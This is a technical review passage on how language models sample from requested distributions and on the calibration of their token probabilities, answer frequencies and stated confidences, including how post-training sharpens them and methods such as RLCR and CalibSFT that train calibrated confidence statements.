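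Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the poor sampling. Across questions, the error in the description had almost no correlation with the error in the pooled answers (0.008). Even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, the descriptions had a smaller error than the pooled answers (0.34 against 0.49).

The study also compares the pooled persona answers with the distribution the same model stated. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the distance between them was 0.51. It fell to 0.29 when Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona between calls. In GPT-4o, the same change reduced the error against the real surveys from 0.46 to 0.36, while random changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. So the answer a model gives most often depends partly on how the question is presented, and pooling answers over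 several versions brings them closer to the distribution the model states for the population.

A model can also state a detailed distribution that is wrong. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) made 300 calls asking Llama 3.3 70B to name one destination for a traveller leaving Indianapolis. At temperature 1, it chose Chicago O'Hare in 97% of calls and Chicago Midway in the rest. When asked for a probability distribution over 300 airports, it spread the probability over 34 and gave the top five only 46% in total. But Llama models of different sizes stated very different distributions. The versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters agreed on the most likely destination for 5% of the traveller profiles, and those with 70 and 405 billion agreed for 30%. At most one of two different distributions can be right about the same travellers, and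 Huang and colleagues had no data on real trips to check them against.

The comparison between O'Hare and the 34 airports also isn't entirely fair, because someone who asks for one destination may want the most suitable one, in which case a model is right to give the same answer every time. This objection doesn't apply to the 70/30 test, where the prompt specified both options and their proportions.

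### Odds that follow from a story

A prompt can also imply odds without stating them. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave models short stories, including one in which Tommy draws a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones. The researchers instructed the models to match their probabilities to the numbers in the story, then read the token probability of each colour as the next word. Red should have had a probability just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

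Other continuations of the sentence can't explain this result, because GPT-4o put practically all its probability on the two colour words in stories of this kind. Lovering and colleagues tested twelve post-trained models on stories about colours and on word problems with the same arithmetic. None of the models did as well as a fixed rule that gives 70% to the more numerous option and 30% to the other.

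The collapse doesn't always favour the more likely option. With 51 purple and 98 white marbles, the chance of purple is 34%. GPT-4o gave it 24.5%, which is reasonably close, but GPT-4o mini gave it 99.8%. GPT-4o mini often chose whichever option came first in the story, regardless of the numbers, and the size of this bias depended on the colours. The order of two words in the prompt probably produced the 99.8%, so that token probability is poor evidence of a belief that the marble would be purple.

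### Base models and the effect of post-training

Post-training worsens the collapse but doesn't cause it. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions on the five targets. The base models needed three example questions and answers in the prompt because they don't reliably follow instructions alone.

| | Base model, average error | Post-trained model, average error |
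|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models didn't sample reliably either. All three had errors of at least 0.30 on the two uneven distributions over five options. One clear exception to the general pattern was the 70/30 split, where post-training reduced Llama's error from 0.15 to 0.02.

OLMo-2's developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training, so we can see how the error builds up. The average error was 0.236 in the base model and 0.321 after training on example replies. It rose to 0.411 after training on preferences between replies, and to 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each stage starts from the result of the one before, so we can't tell from these figures what any stage would do by itself. The error had already grown before training used any rewards, though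 there are reasons to expect rewards for a single best answer to narrow a distribution.

The differences between base and post-trained models might partly reflect the different prompts. To rule this out, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt the same and changed only the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They took the difference between the post-trained and base weights, multiplied it by a factor α, and added it to the base weights:

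$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

At α = 0 this is the base model, at α = 1 it is the post-trained model, and above 1 it exaggerates the effect of post-training.

| | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, average error | 0.198 | 0.291 | 0.459 | 0.519 |
| OLMo-2 (first stage only), average error | 0.236 | 0.254 | 0.317 | 0.410 |

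The error grew with α in both models, and so did the probability of the most likely answer. Further training doesn't seem to raise the error by itself. Qwen2.5-Coder was trained from the same base model on a large amount of additional non-instruction text, and its error was 0.168, slightly below the base model's.

Lovering and colleagues also found that post-trained models had much more concentrated distributions than their base models, but their comparison is harder to interpret. On the stories about colours, the base models gave the two valid words a combined probability of only 30% to 54%. The rest went to other continuations, which need not reflect any doubt about the marble.

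### Newer models and a source of random numbers

Some later models sample better than GPT-4o. When Jang and colleagues repeated their tests on five other post-trained models, GPT-5.4 chose its more frequent option 77% of the time on the 70/30 split. Its average error over the five targets was 0.29, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls that asked for a random number from 1 to 100. Single draws had an error above 0.20 in 21 of the 25 combinations of model and target, while the lists of 20 never had an error above 0.05.

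The newest models tested still have the problem. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, told six models to choose one letter with a given probability and another letter otherwise. He used nine probabilities from 1% to 99% and varied the letters and their order. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the prescribed and the observed frequency when the models reasoned before they answered. In the last column, they could also call a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, but had to decide how to use it.

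| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.80 | 2.13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.65 | 2.69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.50 | 3.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.63 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.37 | 1.37 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.74 | 1.04 |

A rule that always chose the more likely letter, and split its choices evenly at 50%, would have a gap of 15.4 points. The models did almost exactly this. At unequal odds, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen chose the more likely letter every time, and Luna chose the other one in only 6 of 960 replies, when it should have done so in about 166. Reasoning widened Qwen's gap, which was only 9.1 points when it answered immediately. When Nemotron answered immediately, it instead favoured the letter that the prompt named first in the instruction about probabilities, and chose it 56% of the time even when its prescribed probability was 1%.

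With the tool, the remaining gaps were about the size expected from chance alone. Even perfect sampling would have produced a gap of about 2.5 points for Haiku, Luna and Gemini, and 1.3 points for the other three, which Foster tested more often.

Jang and colleagues argue that the models don't need their own source of randomness, because the software that picks the tokens already supplies it. To choose A 70% of the time, the model only has to give A a probability of 0.7. With the tool, the model should instead be nearly certain of each choice. Once the context contains the random number 0.83 and the rule "A if below 0.7", B is the correct answer, and the model can give it a probability near 1. Over many calls, the tool returns a number below 0.7 in 70% of cases, so A still comes up 70% of the time.

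Foster also let the models see their own earlier choices in a series of ten, without the tool. When a letter had a prescribed probability of one third, Gemma chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 series. Independent draws would give that count in about 12. Gemma was adjusting its choices to match the prescribed proportion, much as GPT-4o did when it wrote lists of 20. When the odds were unequal, most of the other models still chose the likelier letter nearly every time.

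In another experiment, the models had to work out the right odds themselves. They played a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player loses. Foster read a random selection of the replies in which models had reasoned first. In all the selected replies from Gemma and Qwen, and all those from Haiku in one of the two roles, the model correctly calculated the proportions in which a player should mix the two actions, but then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma justified this with the words "But since I have to pick one".

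### What a failed draw says about belief

A model that can't produce a 70/30 split on request is a weak sampler, but it may still have the right odds. People are weak samplers too. Lovering and colleagues asked ten volunteers to choose heads or tails as unpredictably as possible in 100-round games. Of the human sequences, 7% passed a statistical test of randomness, compared with 19% for GPT-4o and 98% for sequences from a random number generator. The low human pass rate doesn't suggest that the volunteers were wrong about the odds of a fair coin.

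Always giving the more likely answer also maximizes the chance of being right. If A happens 70% of the time, a forecaster who always says A is right 70% of the time. One who says A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, of the time. Forecasters who want to be right will therefore say A every time, whether they think its probability is 0.7 or 0.99. Their answers show at most which outcome they consider more likely, and GPT-4o mini's tendency to choose the first option shows that a model's answers may not reveal even that.

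Accurate descriptions are better evidence that a model has the right odds, but how much better depends on where the numbers came from. Repeating "70%" from the prompt shows only that the model read it. The calculations in the game show that the models could derive odds from rules. The survey results suggest that GPT-4o had learned roughly how Americans answer certain questions, since the prompt didn't contain that information. Even there, an error of 0.22 means more than a fifth of the probability was on the wrong answers.

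Answer frequencies can still be a useful measure of confidence when a question has one right answer. But when a prompt asks for a draw from a known distribution, a good sampler's answers should vary even though it has no uncertainty about the odds. If a model gives the same answer every time, it is sampling badly, and that 100% frequency is not a reliable measure of its probability for the event.

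## How post-training changes the three probabilities

The sampling experiments showed that post-trained models concentrate their answers more than base models do. The training objectives give a reason to expect this. Base-model training scores the probability the model gave to the next token of a text, whereas reward training scores the answer the model wrote, regardless of how probable it was.

### Log loss and calibration

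Developers train base models to minimize log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that in contexts a model can't tell apart, the next token is A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. If the model gives A a probability of *q*, its average loss is

$$L(q) = -0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln(1-q)$$

If an outcome occurs 60% of the time and a model gives it probability *q*, the average log loss is −0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*). This is 0.984 at *q* = 0.9, 0.693 at *q* = 0.5 and 0.673 at *q* = 0.6. The average loss is always lowest when the model's probability equals the true frequency. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and the Brier score is another example. Log loss therefore pushes a base model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text, even where that text repeats misconceptions.

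Log loss applies to tokens, but people who ask questions care about the meaning of the answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains how calibration over meanings could arise as a by-product of training on tokens. Suppose that, on some kind of question, a base model gives its most probable meaning 70% of the probability, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. If the other 30% is on a single alternative, the choice of meaning contributes 0.696 to the average loss. Lowering the probability of every wording of the most probable meaning until they total 60% would cut this to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They also assume, with only partial theoretical support, that training finds such adjustments whenever they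 are easy to learn.

The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can tell, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give each answer. A model can plausibly do this for the capital of France but not for a long calculation. So Nakkiran and colleagues predicted that base models would be calibrated when they answer directly. They did not expect calibration from models that reason first or have been trained with rewards.

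To test this, they ran more than 650 experiments with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and compared the share of answers in the largest group with how often that group was right. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including models with fewer than a billion parameters.

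They also tested the proposed mechanism more directly by training small add-on networks to predict, from the question alone, how a Qwen2.5 base model's answers to school mathematics problems would be distributed. The model was well calibrated where the add-on predicted this distribution well. This is a correlation across five model sizes and three styles of answer, so it supports the mechanism without proving it.

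### How rewards sharpen a distribution

Now suppose that a model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On questions of some kind, A is right 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and the model has no way to tell which questions are which. If it answers A with probability *q*, its average reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

This is highest when *q* is 1. Like the forecaster in the 70/30 example, the model does best under this reward by answering A every time, which leaves no probability on B.

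In practice, developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let π₀ be the starting model's distribution over answers, π the new one, and *r(a)* the average reward for answer *a*. Training then maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) - \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, a small change in any one probability must have the same effect as a small change in any other, since they have to add up to 1. This means that *r(a)* − β ln(π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)) is the same for every answer, and therefore

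$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model is perfectly calibrated, with 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B, and β is 0.1. The new weights are 0.6 × *e*⁶, or about 242, and 0.4 × *e*⁴, or about 22. Dividing each by their sum gives about 0.92 for A and 0.08 for B. A is still right only 60% of the time, so the model is now overconfident by 32 percentage points. A stronger penalty (β = 1) would have raised A only to about 0.65, and a weaker one (β = 0.05) would have raised it to about 0.99.

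Some developers leave out the penalty. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) approximates a single small step of reward training with a formula of the same form, in which a step size replaces 1/β. Under this approximation the effects of the steps multiply, so ten steps of size 1 take the model from 0.6 to 0.92, and further steps take it closer to 1.

The calculation assumes that the model learns nothing new about which questions have the answer A. Real training also improves accuracy, which may justify some of the extra confidence.

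### Token probabilities before and after

Kadavath and colleagues ran an early test, which they call a quick experiment, on a model that had gone through RLHF. Its token probabilities looked very miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 for every evaluation largely fixed this. They warned that more intensive reward training might cause distortions that changing the temperature can't fix. Tian and colleagues also found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of token probabilities in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

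The sharpening formula shows why a single temperature can correct much of the miscalibration but not all of it. In the example, a temperature of about 5.9 turns 0.92 and 0.08 back into 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose the model also faced easier questions, on which both its starting probabilities and the answers' accuracies were 0.9 and 0.1. The same training would raise 0.9 to 0.99996, and a temperature of 5.9 would lower it to 0.85 rather than the original 0.9. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore predicts a separate temperature for each token, and reports that this improved calibration after RLHF by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. A reward for something other than accuracy could be harder to correct for. If raters liked the tone of B and training made it more probable than A, no temperature would restore the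 order, because temperature never changes which token is most probable.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which plots calibration before and after post-training, became a standard reference for the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), for example, cites it for the view that post-trained models are much worse calibrated than base models. Post-trained models' probabilities can still be useful. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability. The comparison is between two different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of post-training.

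More recently, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families before and after post-training. They also tested whether any increase in calibration error came from the chat format, which marks each message as the user's or the assistant's. The table gives the ECE on MMLU, averaged over the six models.

| | Base model | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
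|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the option letter | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |

Most of the increase in the first row came from post-training itself, and the chat format added a little. The effect varied widely between models. The ECE of the token probabilities rose from 0.057 to 0.109 in Llama 3.1 70B, but from 0.062 to 0.421 in Gemma 3 4B. Gemma was right on 58% of the questions, so it must have given nearly all its chosen answers a probability close to 1. Post-training also raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, far too little to justify the extra confidence. The paper describes the scores in the first row as covering all four options, but they probably cover only the chosen one, because Gemma's Brier score of 0.416 is too high for all four.

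### Instruction tuning or reward training?

Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, and continues with training on preferences or rewards. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) attribute the loss of calibration to instruction tuning. They trained LLaMA 7B on example replies and tested it on predicting ordinary text, completing facts from Wikipedia, and answering MMLU questions. Calibration generally got worse, and it worsened further with a second and third pass through the examples. When they then applied RLHF to one of these models, they found no significant further harm.

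Instruction tuning can harm calibration even though it uses log loss, as pretraining does. Log loss favours calibration only on text like the training text, and only while the model can't memorize it. A model that has seen the same few thousand replies three times can reduce its loss by becoming more confident in them than it should be in replies to new questions. Two other results from Zhu and colleagues fit this explanation. The harm was greater with Alpaca, a set of rather uniform examples written by an OpenAI model, than with more varied examples written by volunteers. The harm was smaller when they trained only a small number of added parameters, using a method called LoRA.

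Nakkiran and colleagues found nearly the opposite in three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and the version with only instruction tuning were both better calibrated than the version also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated.

Several differences could explain the conflict. Zhu and colleagues applied RLHF to a model that instruction tuning had already made worse, and they used LoRA, which had limited the harm in their earlier experiments, so their result is weak evidence about the heavier reward training that Kadavath and colleagues warned about. Zhu and colleagues also measured the probability of a single next token, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues measured the share of sampled answers with the same meaning. A model can become badly calibrated about how a Wikipedia sentence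 continues without becoming badly calibrated about the answers to trivia questions, or the reverse.

Both stages can probably do harm, and the amount probably depends on the examples and on how hard developers train. In the OLMo-2 series, the sampling error grew at every stage, including the first.

The two studies also differ on the effect of model size. Zhu and colleagues found that larger base models were better calibrated, especially on facts, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues found no such relationship. The Pythia models that Zhu and colleagues tested were as small as 70 million parameters, and all of them did barely better than chance on MMLU, so part of the trend may come from models too weak to handle the task.

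### Stated numbers after post-training

The base models' stated percentages were already poorly calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.393 (bottom row of the table), and post-training made them worse. That row isn't directly comparable with the token probabilities above it, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had the models rate all four options in turn, and three of the four are always wrong.

Models trained to reason also tend to state high confidences. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* examines three recent open models on mathematics problems and finds that fewer than 5% of their stated confidences were below 0.5. The confidences stated for wrong answers also clustered at high values.

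Preference training may encourage plain assertions. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) scored different phrasings with a reward model, the program that stands in for human raters during RLHF. Plain statements averaged 4.03, statements with expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. If developers used these scores directly with β = 1, the sharpening formula would multiply the odds of a plain statement over a hedged one by about 360. The scores come from one reward model. Plain statements also outscored emphatic ones, so the scores explain missing hedges better than they explain "I'm 100% sure". Raising the temperature to its maximum didn't stop the tested models from preferring confident wording, although a higher temperature had largely corrected the token probabilities in Kadavath and colleagues' experiment.

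Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-trained models are also more confident in an answer when the chat format presents it as their own. They showed models a question and an answer, placed the answer in either the assistant's message or the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Confidence in the same answer was higher when it was in the assistant's message, by an average of 18 percentage points for stated percentages, 27 for verbal labels such as "high", and 16 for P(True). For GPT-5.2, the differences were 11, 22 and 8 points.

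The researchers inserted each of the four options in turn, so the models hadn't chosen most of these answers. The effect therefore comes from how the conversation presents the answer, not from any record of the model having worked it out. The final question also differed slightly ("your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other), which may account for a little of the difference.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence, which reduced the average ECE of the stated percentages by 0.179. But the models were overconfident, so almost anything that lowered their percentages would have reduced the ECE. The models stated higher confidence when the answer was presented as their own, whether it was right or wrong, so the change of format mainly corrects the overall level of confidence and may not make mistakes easier to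 find.

### Training a model to state calibrated numbers

If rewards for correct answers do nothing for stated confidence, developers can reward the confidence as well. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, answers, and states a confidence *q*. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

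$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the average reward is highest at *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². In the example with A and B, answering A and stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while answering B and stating 40% earns 0.16. Answering A and stating 100% earns 0.20. The best strategy is therefore to give the most likely answer and state its actual chance of being right.

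If Damani and colleagues had used log loss instead of the squared error, the model could have done better by writing nonsense. Answering A with a stated confidence of 60% would earn 0.6 − 0.673, or −0.073, on average, while a deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0. The squared error avoids this because it can never exceed 1.

The strategy that maximizes this reward makes the three probabilities disagree. The model answers A every time, so A's frequency and token probability are both 1, while its stated probability is 0.6. The reward for A is 0.20 higher than the reward for B, the same gap as under the plain reward for correctness, so RLCR sharpens the answers just as strongly. It brings the stated probability closer to accuracy rather than to the other two probabilities.

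The results are good by that standard. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence for two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several passages.

| Model and questions | Before training | Reward for correctness only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA (used in training) | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, six other datasets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
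| Qwen3 8B, mathematics (used in training) | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 8B, general questions | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

The two Qwen2.5 rows come from Damani and colleagues and the two Qwen3 rows from *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors*. The middle column shows that a plain reward for correctness can lower the ECE without making the model's stated confidence any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5's ECE fell to 0.37 only because this training raised its accuracy from 40% to 63%. Its AUROC was 0.50, and both scores are what it would get by stating 100% every time. RLCR kept the accuracy at 62% and raised the AUROC to 0.69.

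Damani and colleagues also measured the average token probability of the answers after the plain training. On HotpotQA, it separated right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR's stated numbers did, with an AUROC of 0.72, but its ECE was 0.36. As with the date question, the reasoning had usually determined the answer before the model gave it, so RLCR's stated numbers are far below the token probabilities normally found at the same place.

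Guo and colleagues used a reward that is algebraically the same as RLCR's and got a similar result. The ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%. They compared the model's output distributions before and after training at every position in its replies and found that the changes were concentrated where it writes its confidence. This suggests that such training mostly changes the confidence the model reports and leaves much of its answering behaviour unchanged.

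Li and colleagues' ConfTuner trains the number without rewarding the answer. It takes the weight *qᵢ* that the model gives to each percentage *i* and minimizes

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

ConfTuner's training needs only a record of whether each answer was right, with no repeated sampling. If an answer has a 66.7% chance of being right, the average loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on 67. Training therefore pushes the model towards a single number, and if it gets there, the stated probability equals the expected stated probability. But both come from the same confidence statement, and the loss doesn't compare either of them with the answer's token-level probability or with how often the answer appears in repeated samples. For Llama 3.1 8B, ConfTuner reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.480 to 0.041 on HotpotQA, which it trained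 on, and from 0.226 to 0.125 on average over four other datasets. For Qwen2.5 7B, ECE on HotpotQA fell less, from 0.631 to 0.421.

A model can also spread its stated probability over all the candidate answers. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, ask for a list of possible answers with probabilities that sum to 1, including "None of the above" for open questions. Without any training, this lowered GPT-4.1's ECE from 0.277 to 0.100 on open questions and from 0.263 to 0.136 on multiple-choice questions, compared with asking for a single confidence. When RLCR-style training was added, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters reached an ECE of 0.093 on open questions, compared with 0.254 after training on single confidences.

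Some of this gain comes from rescaling alone. When ordinary software rescaled GPT-4.1's unnormalized numbers to sum to 1, the ECE on multiple-choice questions was lower still, at 0.109, though the AUROC was slightly worse. A stated distribution can be compared with the shares of sampled answers, for instance by total variation distance. Wang and colleagues score it against the correct answers instead, so their results show better calibration but not whether the model describes its own output distribution any better.

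*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* points out that all reward training of this kind faces an obstacle, because a model can learn only from confidence levels it sometimes states. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% in 99 of 100 replies and 30% in the other. The push towards 30% is then about 25 times weaker than if it stated each number half the time. When the researchers trained Qwen3 8B with RLCR, its stated confidence levels stayed clustered. Its accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10 points lower.

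Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of imitation training before RLCR. They sample 50 solutions to each problem and give each solution a target confidence halfway between the fraction of the 50 that are right and its own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average target across all 50 is 0.6. They then choose examples so that every target value is equally common. With this stage added, RLCR's ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions.

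Of these methods, CalibSFT comes closest to tying the stated probability to an answer's frequency, because the share of right solutions is the frequency of the right answer. This link fails for wrong answers, as it did with Cacioli's targets. If all 20 wrong solutions gave the same answer, that answer's frequency would be 0.4 but its target would be 0.3.

### Answer frequencies

Sampled answers show the same sharpening, because they come from the same distribution. Nakkiran and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, since they measure confidence as the share of 50 samples that give the most common answer. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated by this measure. Typically, the share was higher than the rate at which the most common answer was correct.

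Base models that reasoned before answering mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common answer to a school mathematics problem was nearly always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on school problems, but they were overconfident on harder, competition-style ones.

Using rewards to train a model to reason should sharpen the distribution over whole replies, including the reasoning. In the earlier two-trace example, the model answered A in about 70% of samples, while the token probability after a trace leading to A was 0.99. If A is right on 60% of such questions and B on 40%, the formula with β = 0.1 raises the frequency of A to 0.94 and the token probability after that trace to 0.999. The gap between the two shrinks from 0.29 to 0.05, but only because the answer frequency has become overconfident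 too. Closer agreement between token probabilities and answer frequencies after reasoning training is therefore not a sign of better calibration.

None of the studies above isolates this effect by sampling the same model before and after reasoning training. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors*, a reasoning model solved many problems in all 50 attempts or in none, so 61% of the target confidences were exactly 0 or 1 before any balancing. OpenAI also trained o1-preview to reason, but its answer frequencies roughly matched its accuracy on SimpleQA. This suggests that reward training can teach a model something about which questions it gets wrong, contrary to the calculation's assumption, or that the sharpening can be mild.

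## What a model draws on when it states a confidence

Reward training can change the confidence a model states while leaving most of its answers unchanged, which suggests that the confidence and the answers have partly different sources in the network. The model can't read its token probabilities directly, because the software feeds back into the network only the token it drew. To write "90%" because a token had a probability of 0.9, the model would have to work out that probability again from what the network computed about the earlier text.

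### Asking a model about its next word

Researchers who use language models to study grammar met this problem early, because they can test a model in two ways. They can give it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and read the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next token. Or they can ask it which word is most likely to follow those words, and read the probabilities of "is" and "are" in its reply. A model that could report its own distribution perfectly would give the same probabilities both times.

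Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared prompted judgments with direct probabilities in six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two endings ("arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"), judge whether a sentence was good English, and pick the better of two sentences. The prompted judgments differed from the direct probabilities, which generally did as well or better on the tasks. The mismatch tended to grow as the task and the prompt moved further from next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a model may fail a prompted grammar question even though its probabilities follow the grammatical rule.

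These models are old, and the study is about knowledge of language rather than confidence in facts. A close match would also have been hard to interpret, because models trained on similar text give similar probabilities to the next word. A model could therefore describe its own distribution fairly well just by being good at guessing how English sentences continue. Evidence from inside the network can help show whether a model is drawing on its own distribution or making this kind of guess.

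### Probes, steering and ablation

At every token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers that researchers fit to predict something, such as whether the answer is right. In activation steering, researchers add a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the model runs and see whether its output changes. In ablation, they replace activations with an average, which removes information specific to the current question. A probe can show only that the activations contain some information, while steering and ablation can show that the output depends on it.

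### Confidence stored just after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* uses all three methods to find out when a model forms its confidence. The model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might form a judgment around the time it answers, store it, and retrieve it on request. The Google DeepMind researchers mainly studied Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. Their prompt contained the question, the model's own answer, a line break, a long instruction to choose a confidence label, and a final colon, after which the model wrote its label. The network's computation at each token can use only that token and earlier ones, so the activations at the line break can't depend on the request for a confidence.

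Steering at the line break nevertheless raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also changed it, but in later layers, 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect. Ablating either the line break or the colon partly disrupted the stated confidence.

The researchers also copied the line break's activations from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt hadn't changed. Copying between two high-confidence questions didn't have this effect, so the line break's activations must contain information about confidence and not just the content of the answer.

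In another test, the researchers cut the connections between chosen tokens. Cutting the final colon off from the question and the answer changed the stated confidence in about 10% of cases, no more than a control cut did. The model evidently wasn't reassessing the answer when it wrote its confidence. With a shorter prompt, cutting the colon off from the line break changed about 21% of the stated confidences. Cutting the line break off from the answer in earlier layers changed about 20%. This suggests that information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

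However, these cuts left most stated confidences unchanged, and with the longer prompt, cutting the colon off from the line break had no effect. The researchers suggest that the information can also pass through the instruction's hundred or more tokens. They describe storage and retrieval as the main route in the cases they studied, but perhaps not the only one. Their results were broadly similar for Qwen2.5 7B and for Magistral Small, a model that reasons before it answers.

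The answer's token probabilities explain little of what the model stores. Six measures based on them together accounted for 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while a probe on the line break's activations at one layer accounted for 38%. (Another part of the paper gives about 75% for the line break.) The probe has an advantage because it can use thousands of numbers instead of six, but a second result also supports this conclusion. Steering or ablating the activations at the token just before the answer, where the network produces the probabilities for the answer's first token, had no effect on the stated confidence.

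So Gemma's stated confidence draws on more than its token probabilities. The paper interprets the extra information as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But this information evidently didn't make the stated confidence a better guide to mistakes, since the average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71.

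### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) searched the activations of models from three families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, for information about how likely the model was to be right. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and measured the share that were correct. They then trained a probe to predict this share from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances of being right without solving the problem.

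The weights of each probe define a direction in the space of possible activations. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between the accuracy probe's direction and the confidence probe's direction stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle. Quantities on perpendicular axes can also be correlated. For example, a chart can plot height and weight on perpendicular axes even though taller people tend to be heavier.

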